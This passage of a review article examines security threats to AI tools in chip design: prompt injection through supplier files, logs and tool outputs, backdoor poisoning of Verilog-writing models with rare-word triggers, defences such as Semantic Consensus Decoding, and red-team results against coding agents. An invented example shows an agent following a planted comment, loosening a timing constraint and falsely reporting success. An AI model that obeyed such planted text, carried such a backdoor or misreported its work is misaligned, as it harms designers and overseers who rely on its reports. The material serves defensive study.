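But the vendor documents these special comments, and the tool ignores all others. A design house can search incoming files for them and can refuse to run a stranger's script. There is no such list of the text a language model will treat as an instruction, because its instructions and the material it is working on arrive as one stream of text with no fixed grammar to separate them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material that the model then follows as an instruction.

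Agents read a great deal of such material. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han et al., 2026) surveys 115 research systems, 63 of which start from text or documents written by people. Other inputs include tool manuals, timing constraints and records of earlier designs. Agents also read error messages from other tools, which often quote names from the file that caused the error. A supplier who chooses those names therefore has a small influence on what the agent reads just before it writes its next command.

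Prompt injection is harder to fix than Mavurapu and colleagues' malicious files. Both let a supplier run commands on the design house's computer, which seems to support the sceptic, but the files need a bug and stop working once the developers fix it. Prompt injection uses the model's ability to follow written instructions, which is the reason for having the model. Knechtel and colleagues call prompt injection "a fundamental architectural vulnerability" in agents. Filters and training can make it less likely to succeed, but a patch can't remove it as it would a parsing error.

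The sceptic's comparison does work in one case, the AGENTS.md file of project instructions that coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for. Nvidia explains that these agents treat the file as trusted by design. It is much like a conventional tool's start-up script, and a company can protect it in the same way, by controlling who may edit it. But the company can't do this for every manual, comment and log file that an agent might read.

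### Can anyone repeat the run?

Liu and colleagues note that an outdated constraints file, an incompatible library or an incomplete checkpoint can make results impossible to reproduce, and none of these problems involves an AI model. Language models add randomness, because they normally pick each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Engineers can turn off this random selection, and Knechtel and colleagues report that doing so helps when a model writes the formal properties used in verification.

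They also cite a study that tried 108 combinations of such settings on several open models. For the same model, the share of test problems solved differed by up to 25.5 percentage points between the best and worst combinations. That difference is between settings, not repeated runs, so it doesn't measure how much the output varies by chance. Because settings can change the results this much, a company has to record them along with the model's version if it wants to reconstruct what happened. With a hosted model even that may not be enough, because the provider can change the model.

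Poor repeatability makes an attack easier to hide, though it doesn't give an attacker access. If engineers suspect that a conventional tool has been tampered with, they can run a clean copy on the same files and investigate any difference between the netlists. Two runs of an untampered AI tool may differ anyway, so a difference is weak evidence of tampering, and an odd piece of logic looks like another of the model's mistakes. Keeping a complete record of each run lets investigators see what the tool did even if they can't reproduce the run.

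Zang and colleagues answer a broader version of this worry, that using such models in chip design is like "using dice to guide a scalpel". They argue that the agent only makes proposals, which conventional compilers, timing tools and layout checkers accept or reject. The final design therefore comes from a random search with a fixed test at the end. This is reassuring for the properties that the test covers. Liu and colleagues found that, of the 63 systems that start from human text, 52 produced some kind of checking result, but only two took an independent reference as input, such as a trusted model of the correct behaviour. If a tool derives its checks from the specification, passing them does not show that the design meets requirements the specification leaves out.

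### A longer list of suppliers

A design house already depends on outsiders for circuit blocks, gate libraries and plug-ins. *RTLGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against poisoned code-writing models, says the danger closely parallels the long-standing risks of third-party blocks. Companies can therefore draw on some experience in testing and isolating what a supplier sends. A model is harder to check than a circuit block, which is one design from a named company that engineers can examine before they use it. The model can produce a different design for every request, and many of the people who contributed to its training data are unknown even to its maker.

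HDLdebugger, a research tool for repairing hardware code, shows how many parties can be involved in an AI design tool. Its makers fine-tuned Meta's Code Llama model on 92,143 code examples from Huawei. According to Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, the tool also retrieves material through search engines. Corrupting Meta's model could affect every tool built on it, while corrupting the Huawei examples would affect only HDLdebugger and would probably take an insider. Planting a false document in the search results would require no access to the training, but the document would have to turn up in response to the right question.

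Many AI tools instead search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and add relevant passages to the model's input. Anyone who can add a document to the store can get text into that input. Connectors, which link the model to other programs, are closer to ordinary plug-ins. Liu and colleagues point out that MCP and similar standards do not record the policies that apply to a factory's process data or a supplier's design IP. A connector built to such a standard may therefore transfer a file correctly without indicating that the file must not reach an outside model.

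Some familiar precautions still help. The security researchers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's earlier article list corrupted downloads and updates among five weaknesses of AI in chip development. A digital signature can reveal that someone altered a model file in transit, as it can for a program, but it can't show whether the training data were sound.

### What leaves the company, and what the tool may do

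Conventional tools contact licence servers, and engineers send vendors test cases when something breaks. The engineers usually choose what to send, and can cut a design down to the part that shows the fault. A hosted model needs design material for its ordinary work, so each request can send confidential text to the provider. The provider, or someone who breaks into its systems, could misuse that text.

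The risk of exposing confidential designs to an outside provider depends mainly on where the model runs. A company that runs the model on its own machines avoids most of this risk, while one that uses GPT-Synopsys must send its requests to OpenAI's computers. A local model still creates one risk with no obvious counterpart in conventional tools. If a company fine-tunes it on confidential designs, the model may reproduce parts of them for anyone allowed to query it, so the weights need the same protection as the designs.

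A script for a conventional design tool runs with all the permissions of the engineer who started it, so it can already overwrite a design or delete a directory. But the engineer can read the script before running it. An AI agent chooses each action as it goes, partly based on what it has just read, so the engineer can't read the full sequence of actions beforehand.

William Wang, the chief executive of ChipAgents, tells Semiconductor Engineering that an agent should have the same privileges as its user. This would prevent an agent from opening projects that the engineer can't, but it is probably too permissive. An engineer with access to confidential files from two competing suppliers knows not to copy one supplier's work into the other's folder, but an agent with the same access might do it if a document contained an instruction to do so. Nvidia's stricter advice for coding agents in general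 is to limit their network access and either disable automatic execution or allow only commands on an approved list.

The sceptic's reply is weakest when one agent reads a stranger's document, opens confidential files and contacts an outside server in the same session. Ordinary programs do each of these things separately, but an agent that does all three gives whoever wrote the document a possible way to obtain the files.

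### What engineers and vendors say

The full title of Semiconductor Engineering's article calls agents "lots of little black boxes", and most of the people interviewed want to confine them. Mike Ellow of Siemens describes giving an AI a task with fixed boundaries and letting it work within them. He adds that engineers also leave an agent to find the best way to do the task. Paul Graykowski of Cadence describes a more modest approach, a prompt for each tool that draws on the company's own documentation. "We're super-constraining it," he says of the next step. Cadence's ChipStack now goes well beyond a prompt for each tool.

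Borza considers simple agents with a single task the least risky and is more concerned about groups of agents that may adapt to one another's behaviour. The vendors have since moved towards groups of agents. Cadence's AgentStack directs other agents, and Liu and colleagues describe Synopsys's AgentEngineer as supporting agents that coordinate across tasks.

Scott Best of Rambus, which makes security circuits, is the most pessimistic. He says "there is currently no safety mechanism," meaning an automatic monitor that stops an agent when it oversteps. His claim is too broad if "safety mechanism" includes restrictions on tools and files. It is fairer when applied to "self-verifying" workflows, because testing a circuit against an older engine does not show whether the agent opened a file it had no reason to open.

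The article also suggests that AI is much less risky in verification than in design, because several levels of testing follow. This seems doubtful when there is an attacker. Basu and colleagues rated a corrupted verification tool as stealthy, with no later check to catch it.

### How the surveys list the threats

Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security*, count 21 publications in this area in 2023, 86 in 2024 and about 250 in 2025. Much of the security work they review uses models to find flaws, or to insert and detect Trojans. This work seldom examines attacks on the models themselves.

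The 2024 survey by Wang, Alrahis and colleagues has a similar emphasis. They ask whether language models make Trojans easier to insert, can leak the designs they were trained on, and can help engineers build more secure chips. In discussing Trojans, they consider an attacker who asks a model for help. They cover threats to the models themselves in a short paragraph under future directions, where they warn that untrusted data can lead to unreliable models and vulnerable designs.

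In December 2025, Zang and colleagues came closer to a list of threats to the tool. They list Trojans and hallucinations as threats to the model, and compromised artifacts and data privacy as threats to the infrastructure. Compromised artifacts include malicious rule files for layout checks and scripts injected into tools. The list is useful, but it mixes attacks with unintended errors, and some of its support looks thin. For example, as support for the danger of poisoned training data, they cite a paper whose title is about using language models to detect Trojans.

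In a May 2026 survey, Knechtel and colleagues listed backdoors, contamination, misaligned safeguards and the leakage of design IP as risks. Contamination means that the answers to a test were in the training data, which inflates the model's score. It can happen without an attacker, but it undermines the evidence a buyer would use to judge the tool. The survey mentions prompt injection in only one sentence, in its passage on misaligned safeguards, which refuse legitimate requests and let disguised harmful ones through. This is a serious gap because the survey also describes the move from passive assistants to autonomous agents.

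An August follow-up, *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026), partly fills this gap. It keeps the same four headings but adds a short account of defences, which would separate untrusted instructions from the system's own and screen the text before the agent acts on it. It gives no figures for how well these defences work in a chip-design tool.

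### Has anyone published a threat model for these tools?

Nobody appears to have published a threat model that covers an AI design tool as a whole. Wang and colleagues' HarmChip benchmark includes a brief threat model, but its adversary is a rogue designer or an outside user of the tool, so it covers misuse.

The closest threat model is in *SABLE* (Li and Kim, 2026). In this system, a hosted language model chooses component values for analog circuits, and Cadence's tools simulate the circuits on the design company's own computers. The assets include the chip factory's confidential transistor data, the names of proprietary cells, file paths, and passwords for online services. The adversary is the model's provider, which may store and study everything it receives and return malicious commands, but is assumed not to break into the company's computers.

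Li and Kim then state which attacks they block. The model can call only 28 approved functions and change only listed design variables, and the system rejects commands hidden inside a variable's name. Local software, rather than the model, decides whether the circuit meets its specification. In their tests, 7 of 11 models completed an oscillator task under these restrictions, and 4 of 11 completed a harder amplifier task. The restrictions therefore didn't make the tool useless, but the tests don't show how much they reduced its performance.

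They also acknowledge three remaining gaps. A filter removes confidential names from the text sent to the provider, but it can miss a name that matches none of its patterns. The provider could also combine many permitted measurements to work out some of the factory's transistor data. Their list of attacks covers only the boundary with the provider, so it leaves out poisoned training data and a supplier's document that misleads the model.

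## Can the model be corrupted before anyone uses it?

Researchers have planted backdoors in open models several times by adding bad examples to the training data. They did this to neural networks that check chip layouts and, later, to language models that write Verilog. In most of the experiments that measured it, the planted behaviour appeared in more than 80% of the cases the attacker targeted. None of these experiments involved a commercial vendor's tool, so they are most relevant to companies that fine-tune a model themselves or download one.

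### How a few examples become a backdoor

A company that wants a language model to write Verilog usually fine-tunes a general model on thousands of pairs, each made up of an English request and the code that answers it. An attacker poisons this data by adding their own pairs. In the slow-adder attack that Knechtel and colleagues describe, the attacker's pairs have a rare word in the request and a slow adder in the answer. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to associate the word with the slow adder. The model then has a backdoor, with the word as its trigger and the slow adder as its payload.

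Hardware Trojans also have triggers and payloads, and one attack can involve both a model trigger and a hardware trigger. The model trigger is in the engineer's request and makes the model write bad code. If that code contains a Trojan, the Trojan has its own trigger, such as a rare signal in the finished chip.

The attacker doesn't need to control the training process, but somebody has to supply the trigger later. An insider can type it deliberately, while an outsider depends on an honest engineer typing it. An outsider's best trigger is therefore a word that is rare in the training data but plausible in a request.

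The model's ordinary performance changes little because it still learns from the clean examples, which resemble requests without the trigger. Larger models seem to learn the extra association more easily. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models from one family, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, and found that the average success rate of the attacks rose with model size from 79% to 94%.

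Researchers measure such attacks with two ratios:

poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

attack success rate = triggered test inputs that produce the payload ÷ all triggered test inputs

If 40 of 2,000 training pairs come from the attacker, the poisoning rate is 2%. If engineers then make 50 requests that contain the trigger and get a slow adder 45 times, the attack success rate is 90%. A model that always wrote slow adders would score 100% without having a backdoor, so researchers also test the model on ordinary tasks. For Verilog, they usually report pass@1 on the VerilogEval benchmark, meaning the share of test problems that the model's first answer solves.

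### The first target was a layout checker

A lithographic hotspot is a pattern in a layout that obeys the factory's design rules but is still likely to print badly. Simulation can find hotspots, but it is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to recognise them in images of the layout. In 2020, Liu, Tan, Karri and Garg showed that a dishonest layout engineer could corrupt such a network through the layouts they contribute to the company's training set. In *Bias Busters*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) repeated the attack, looked for a defence, and reported that the attack requires poisoning less than 4% of the training examples.

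The engineer adds a small metal shape to harmless patterns. The shape touches nothing, follows the spacing rules and also occurs in genuine layouts. The patterns are still harmless, so a company that checks their labels by simulation finds nothing wrong. After training on enough of these examples, the network learns to classify patterns containing the shape as safe, and the engineer can hide a real hotspot by drawing the shape beside it. The company wastes design time if it discovers the hotspot before manufacture, and more of the finished chips will be defective if it doesn't.

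In the repeat experiment, Liu and colleagues used 20,000 clean patterns and 2,194 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of about 10%. The attack hid 81% of the marked hotspots from a smaller network and 84% from a larger one, while accuracy on clean patterns changed by about one percentage point. The backdoor didn't cause all of these misses, because networks trained only on clean data also missed 18% and 10% of the marked hotspots, respectively. Only 106 of the 999 test hotspots could take the shape at the chosen position and still pass the checks, so an engineer who wanted to hide one particular hotspot might not be able to.

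General-purpose defences did not transfer well. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, but the shape it produced looked nothing like the real one. Other defences need examples that are certain to be clean, which the company doesn't have if the attacker is on its staff.

Liu and colleagues instead made many copies of every training pattern, moved some of the edges in each copy by tiny distances, and simulated it to see whether it was a hotspot. A few copies of harmless patterns turned out to be hotspots. Where the original contained the attacker's shape, these hotspot copies did too, so the network could no longer use the shape as a sign of safety. With 500 copies per pattern, the attack success rate fell to 3% for the smaller network and 1% for the larger, with no loss of accuracy on clean patterns.

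Each copy took about 0.9 seconds to prepare on one processor thread, so 500 copies of every pattern would take about 115 days, although the work divides easily among many processors. Far fewer copies give most of the benefit, since 50 brought the smaller network's figure to 8% and 25 brought the larger one's to 5%. This is a good defence for hotspot detectors, but it depends on a trusted simulator that can label every new example, and no comparable tool can determine whether a piece of Verilog is what an engineer wanted.

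In *PoisonedGNN* (2023), Alrahis and colleagues also studied backdoors in graph neural networks, which process a circuit as a set of connected elements. Yang and colleagues report that the targets were hardware security systems, so this work concerns models that check circuits rather than design them.

### RTL-Breaker and the slow adder

In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to study backdoors in language models that write hardware code. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on the public Verilog that VeriGen's developers had collected, after removing files with syntax errors and irrelevant comments. Poisoned samples made up 4% to 5% of the data. For example, they used four or five poisoned samples and 95 clean ones for a memory block. They used GPT-3.5 to generate variations of both the poisoned and clean samples, so that the model would learn to tell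 a triggered request from an ordinary one.

They carried out five case studies, each with ten designs, and put the trigger in a different place each time.

| Where the trigger was | Circuit | What the backdoored model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the request | 4-bit adder | A correct adder of a slower type |
| A code comment | Priority encoder, which picks the most urgent request | A wrong output for one input pattern |
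| The module's name | Arbiter, which shares a resource among four users | An unfair choice for one pattern of requests |
| A signal's name | Queue for data | A queue that discards one particular value |
| A Verilog construct | Memory | A fixed wrong value at one address |

The adder is the most interesting case because its only flaw is its speed. The clean model wrote an adder that works out the carries in advance, while the backdoored model wrote a simpler one that works out each carry only after the one before it. Mankali and colleagues don't report how much slower the second adder was. The difference is probably small over four bits, but it would matter more in a 64-bit adder.

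The model with the module-name trigger scored 0.97 times as well as the clean model on VerilogEval, and the one with the signal-name trigger scored 0.95 times as well. Mankali and colleagues conclude that the benchmark could not detect the payloads. They note that few of its prompts contain rare words, so it seldom triggers a payload. The scores show that a buyer can't find a backdoor by running a standard benchmark, but not that the bad code would pass a test. With four users, the arbiter has only 16 possible patterns of requests, and a test that tried all of them would expose the unfair choice.

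The study also leaves out some information a threat model would need. Mankali and colleagues write that the backdoored model produces the payload "systematically and reliably", but give no attack success rate. They did not use established hardware Trojans as payloads, because they considered this "arguably trivial", and they did not run the generated code through the rest of a design flow. They accept that the usual testing and verification might catch some payloads, and that an attacker would have to design around those checks.

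Yang and colleagues later tested a trigger of the RTL-Breaker type on three other models, and it succeeded in 82% to 98% of cases. Their payload was two extra lines that copy the circuit's inputs and tell the synthesis tool to keep the copy. Because the rest of the circuit works normally, the triggered code still passed functional tests. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 42% of the VerilogEval problems when trained on clean data, and 44% to 47% when poisoned and triggered.

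The harm from this payload is doubtful, though. Yang and colleagues describe it as a hidden register that captures the inputs for an attacker to recover later from the chip's side effects, such as its power use. But by the normal rules of Verilog, their printed code creates a second set of wires and stores nothing, and they did not demonstrate any leak. The payload is more useful as a sign that the backdoor has fired than as an example of sabotage.

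### Comparing two versions of the request

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* mainly proposes a defence. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers will nearly always hide a trigger in words that don't affect what the circuit has to do, such as a request for "clean code", because a trigger that changed something like the number of bits would risk producing a circuit that fails its tests. They therefore trained a small language model to reduce each request to its functional requirements, so that a request for a secure 8-bit counter with clean code becomes one for an 8-bit counter.

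The main model then scores every possible next piece of text twice, once from the full request and once from the short one. The defence blends the two:

blended score = short score + w × (full score − short score), where w = e^(−βD)

D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β controls how strict the defence is. If both requests lead to the same scores, D is 0 and w is 1, so the defence changes nothing. With the default β of 1.5, a D of 2 makes w about 0.05, and whatever the short request left out has almost no effect.

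Yang and colleagues tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder in versions with about 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 12,000 pairs, of which 5%, or roughly 600, were poisoned. One attack used a meaningless string as its trigger, another a harmless-looking sentence, and the third an adjective, as in RTL-Breaker. The table averages the results over all nine combinations of model and attack. ResBench is a second benchmark, with 56 problems that are more realistic.

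| Defence | Attack success, VerilogEval | Attack success, ResBench | Pass@1, VerilogEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 92.9% | 41.2% |
| Delete the five most unusual tokens | 60.3% | 11.9% | 35.3% |
| Translate into Chinese and back | 68.6% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase with GPT-5 | 23.9% | 13.3% | 40.0% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2% | 1.4% | 43.8% |

For comparison, the same models trained on clean data had an average pass@1 of 39.7% on VerilogEval. The defence seems to reduce code quality little, if at all. For the two models other than CodeLlama, pass@1 with the defence was within about 1.3 points of the poisoned model without it. CodeLlama accounts for most of the apparent improvement with the defence, which is partly suspect because its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of VerilogEval's 156 problems. They fit 132 problems for one attack and 84 for the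 other two, which suggests that some problems were left out.

The 1.4% average for ResBench is also slightly too low. CodeLlama's figure in that average matches the results for a stricter β of 2.5, and with the default setting the average would be 2.6%. Neither problem changes the main result, a very large drop in attack success.

The defence also remained effective when Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for Qwen2.5-Coder. At 1%, the attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time without the defence and 1.5% with it. At 10%, the figures were 97.0% and 4.7%. The main model processes two requests instead of one, but after optimisation it produced 512 tokens (short pieces of text) in about 1.5 seconds. The small model adds up to 0.2 seconds per request. Two engineers checked 100 of its shortened requests and found that 80 were complete, 17 had minor faults and three had lost something important.

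The larger uncertainty is how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about it. Yang and colleagues discuss such an adaptive attacker but did not test one. They tested an extreme version of the defence, whose short request gives only the circuit's name, inputs and outputs. This stopped every attack at the default β, but pass@1 fell from 45.9% to 17.1%, because different circuits, such as an adder and a multiplier, can have the same inputs and outputs.

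They also argue that triggers in the functional requirements are impractical, because a suitable combination would have to be rare in ordinary use but common enough in the training data for the model to learn it. *RTL-Breaker* is evidence against this. One of its case studies puts the trigger in a signal's name, and another puts it in a construct that determines when the circuit responds to its clock. The small model is meant to preserve interface and timing details, so it would probably pass on both triggers. Yang and colleagues tested only the adjective and assume the attacker does not change the interface description.

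Yang and colleagues also prove that no trigger can shift the blended scores by more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25 with the default β, but the proof relies on the strong assumption that D is as large as the shift itself. D averages over the model's whole vocabulary, so if a trigger raised one score out of 32,000 by 10 and left the rest unchanged, D would be about 0.06 and w about 0.92. Most of the shift would then survive. The attacks in the experiments evidently had broader effects, because the defence stopped them. An attacker who trained the model with this defence in mind might do better.

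### Can a company clean its training data?

Simple filters on the training data either miss the poisoned code or remove too much. A syntax check misses it because the poisoned code compiles. Mankali and colleagues tried deleting all comments from the training data to remove any triggers hidden in them. The model's pass@1 became 1.62 times worse, equivalent to a fall from 40% to about 25%. Comments evidently help the model connect English with Verilog.

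A stricter filter runs each training example through a functional test. Yang and colleagues did this to a public collection of 27,000 pairs and kept 12,000, discarding more than half. The filter would remove many careless or broken examples, and probably some crude payloads. But it would keep the slow adder, and a Trojan whose trigger never occurs in the tests.

Provenance records show where each example came from, so a company can exclude unknown contributors. If it later finds a poisoned example, it can remove everything else from the same source and retrain. The records don't help much against a trusted employee or a supplier whose earlier work was honest. None of these studies measures how many poisoned examples a filter or a provenance rule would have caught.

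Small training sets need particular care because an attacker can poison them with few samples. Wang and colleagues list NSPG, a model fine-tuned on 4,427 sentences from hardware documentation to find security properties. To poison 1% of that set, an attacker would need 44 sentences. LLM4SecHW used 15,000 samples from the revision histories of open-source designs, which normally have outside contributors. There, 1% would be 150 samples.

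### Downloaded models and unsafe files

A company that downloads a finished model can't filter the training data. *RTLGuard* describes why design houses might accept this risk. Confidentiality, cost and delays make hosted models unattractive, but few companies have enough good Verilog to train their own, so they may use a model that a stranger has fine-tuned. That stranger controls the whole training process and can add as much poisoned data as they like.

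The experiments in *RTLGuard* used a poisoning rate of 80%, fine-tuning four models on 8,000 examples with Trojans and 2,000 clean ones. Attack success was between 68% and 94%, but ordinary performance fell sharply, with pass@1 dropping from 32% to 19% for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and from 57% to 29% for CodeV-R1. A buyer who knew CodeV-R1's usual score would therefore have good reason to reject this copy, whereas the subtler attacks at a 5% poisoning rate gave no such warning.

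In the proposed repair, the company fine-tunes a small "teacher" model on examples it trusts. It then trains the suspect model on the same examples while pushing its outputs and internal representations towards the teacher's. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, this cut attack success from 91% to 16% and raised pass@1 to 46%. Training on the trusted examples without a teacher cut attack success to 30%, so the examples alone account for much of the benefit.

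The best result used a clean teacher model of the same size and type as the suspect one, but a company with such a teacher could use it instead of repairing the suspect model. The repair makes more sense with a smaller teacher, but it works less well, and attack success was still 32% with a teacher of 1.5 billion weights. CodeV-R1 is the more realistic test, since a company might download it for abilities that it can't easily reproduce. There, the repair reduced attack success to 16%, but pass@1 recovered only to 31%, compared with 57% originally.

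The researchers used a language model to label whether each output contained a Trojan. A second model's labels gave the same rate in one comparison, and manual checks agreed with more than 90% of the labels. The researchers didn't test the repair against an attacker who had prepared for it. They also don't report how often the poisoned models wrote Trojans without a trigger, which matters because so much of the data was poisoned. Machine unlearning is another possible repair, though Knechtel and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to remove confidential designs.

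Someone could also tamper with the weights after an honest developer has released them. A digital signature exposes such a change only if the customer checks it and the developer's signing key is safe.

The file that contains the model can be dangerous even if the weights are sound. Many developers have stored models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can include commands that run as soon as a program loads it. If an engineer opens a malicious pickle file on a design server, the attacker gets much the same access as from the malicious circuit files that Mavurapu and colleagues studied. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing the weights as plain data, but they don't protect against a backdoor, which is part of the weights. The studies of Verilog models don't test attacks through the model file, so the case that such attacks threaten chip design rests on how the file formats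 work.

### Who could reach the training data?

An outsider's chance of poisoning a vendor's closed model depends mainly on how much public code the vendor trains it on. The experiments also make the attack considerably easier by adding the poison directly to a fairly small fine-tuning set. Poisoning 1% of HDLdebugger's 92,143 examples would take about 920 poisoned examples, and reaching the same rate in the far larger collections used to train general language models would take many more.

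It isn't clear, however, that the percentage of poisoned data is what matters. Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but not the size of the dataset, so their results can't show whether an attacker needs to poison 1% of the data or 120 examples. If a fixed number is enough, a large training set offers much less protection. Answering this question would tell us more about the risk to closed models than another demonstration on a small open one would.

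The assumed access is more believable for a model that a company fine-tunes itself. The company's engineers contribute to the archive as part of their jobs, as in the hotspot attack, and the archive may also contain blocks from suppliers. An insider knows which names and phrases colleagues use, so they can more easily choose a trigger that someone will type. An insider could often sabotage a design directly, but poisoning the model is more attractive if they want to affect projects they can't open, or expect to have left the company before anyone finds the damage.

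The company has an advantage because it can inspect and retrain its own model. The repair in *RTLGuard* requires the weights, and Semantic Consensus Decoding requires the scores for every possible next token. A customer of a closed hosted model normally has no access to the weights and at best limited access to the scores, so the vendor would have to apply these defences. The customer can still check the code the model returns and control which documents it reads while it works.

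## Can an agent that runs the design tools be misled, or overstep on its own?

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data can still try to mislead the model by planting text in what it reads while it works. Researchers have taken control of popular coding agents this way, though they succeeded less often against newer ones. Nobody appears to have published such a test on an agent that runs EDA tools. Most of the evidence from chip design is about agents that went wrong without an attacker, by passing a check without doing the underlying task.

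### What the agent reads, and who wrote it

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, and the program runs it and appends the output to the text the model has already read. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

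In chip design, the request is often a script in Tcl, the command language of most EDA tools. *OpenLayout* (2026), a research platform for physical design, divides the loop among several agents. A worker agent keeps an EDA tool session open and writes Tcl scripts, partly from skill files, which are written procedures for particular kinds of job. An analyser reads the long logs from stages such as placement and routing, a debugger tries to repair errors, and an optimiser takes over when the debugger runs out of attempts. All the agents share one record of the design, so a false statement from one agent could mislead the rest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the MCP interface, includes this kind of spread between agents.

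The agent in *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) needed an average of 53 interactions with EDA tools to take a design through the whole physical flow. An engineer who read every output before the agent acted on it would lose much of the time the agent saves.

| What the agent reads | Who could write to it |
|---|---|
| The task and the specification | The engineer, and any customer or colleague who contributes text |
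| Third-party RTL code and its comments | The supplier, or a contributor if the block is open source |
| Constraint files and scripts | Colleagues, suppliers, other agents |
| Tool logs and error messages | The tool's vendor, and indirectly whoever chose the names in the design files |
| Manuals and application notes | The vendor, the supplier, anyone who can edit the company's internal pages |
| Retrieved documents and code examples | Anyone who can add to the retrieval store, or to a site it copies from |
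| Skill files and project instructions | Colleagues, or a stranger who published the file |
| Descriptions and outputs of connected tools | Whoever runs the connector |

Few of these people need access to the design house's computers. A supplier sends files because the contract requires it, and the company's own staff then give them to the agent. Chip specifications also contain many diagrams, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) lists images as an entry point because the text an agent extracts from them can steer its later actions.

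### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker controls some or all of the agent's input and might, for instance, append a command to a request. In the indirect form, the attacker puts instructions in outside data that the agent is likely to retrieve. With an AI design tool, the direct form matters mainly if the user is hostile or an honest engineer pastes in a stranger's text, while the indirect form works even if the engineer never sees the instructions.

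Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. The program around the model can label which text came from the engineer and which from a file, and developers train models to give the engineer's text priority. But the model learns this priority only from examples, and the training can fail on text unlike them.

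An agent also cannot ignore every instruction in its inputs. EDA error messages routinely contain instructions to define a missing clock or rerun an earlier step, and a useful agent follows them. A specification is almost entirely instructions. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the engineer's goal, and a well-written injection appears to serve it.

A poisoned document in a retrieval store can cause harm without containing an instruction, because the model may copy a bad example. In *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), Lin and colleagues added examples of vulnerable software from public records of security flaws to the store of a code-writing system, which then wrote vulnerable code substantially more often. The experiment covered only software, but a flawed circuit could plausibly do the same harm in the store of a system such as *DeepV* (2025), which uses retrieval to write Verilog.

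Unlike poisoned training data, a poisoned document takes effect immediately, without retraining. It affects only the requests that retrieve it, and the company can end the attack by deleting the document, if it can identify which one is responsible.

### An illustration: from a comment to a constraint file

In this invented example, a chip design company buys a block that will use the sums from the company's own 64-bit adder. An engineer asks an agent to connect the two and make the result run at 1 GHz, which gives a signal 1 nanosecond to get from one register to the next. The constraint file states this limit and lists exceptions, such as paths that the timing tool should ignore because their signals hardly ever change.

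A comment in the supplier's RTL code falsely says that the input from the adder is such a path and that the customer should add an exception for it. The agent reads the comment. Later, the timing report shows that the path through the adder takes 1.1 nanoseconds, which is 0.1 too long. Instead of redesigning the adder, the agent adds the exception. The timing tool stops reporting the path, and the agent tells the engineer that the design meets its target.

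The RTL code and the netlist still describe a correct adder. The sums are right in simulation, but some will be wrong in a chip running at full speed.

An honest supplier could write the same comment about a path that really changes slowly, so a filter can't reject it for its wording. Even without the recommendation, the agent could reach the same decision from the false statement alone, and a defence that searches data for hidden commands would then find nothing.

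An agent has some reason to weaken the timing constraints instead of redesigning the circuit, because redesign often fails. *TicTacBench* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 circuits that missed their timing targets, and the best agent fixed 53.3% of them. Weakening the constraints would not have helped in that test, because the agents could submit only RTL code and the researchers then repeated the layout and timing analysis in a clean environment. An agent with write access to the real constraint file does not face those restrictions.

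### Red-team tests on general coding agents

In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested six agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. They assumed the user had connected the agent to an outside tool run by the attacker. The user then made a harmless request for a maze game. The attack succeeded if the agent used its own command-line access to download and run the attacker's program.

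The tool's description led the agent to call the tool before doing anything else, and the tool's output then contained an instruction to run the command, supposedly to finish setting up. When the researchers put everything in the description, the attack rarely worked. They suggest that a model treats a description as reference material but an output as guidance on what to do next. The output is also the last text the model reads before it acts. If this is right, logs deserve particular attention in a chip-design agent, because the model reads them at the same point.

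Xie and colleagues later repeated the tests on newer releases of five of the agents, making up to ten attempts for each pairing of agent and model. The table shows the success rate for each agent, averaged over the models tested. The earlier models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the later ones GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Agent | Earlier release, earlier models | Later release, earlier models | Later release, later models |
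|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 80% | 84% | 44% |
| Cursor | 87% | 15% | 6% |
| Trae | 60% | Not tested | 50% |
| Windsurf | 80% | 84% | 28% |
| Copilot | 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The study's claim of success against every pairing is true only of the earlier releases. With later releases and later models, the attack failed every time in 11 of 18 pairings.

One reason is that Cursor and Claude Code now show the model only the names of connected tools at first, so the misleading description doesn't reach it. The researchers tested Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on both releases of Cursor, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% for each model to 10% for Sonnet 4 and 20% for Sonnet 4.5. Cline and Windsurf haven't made this change, and the earlier models were as easy to hijack on their later releases as before.

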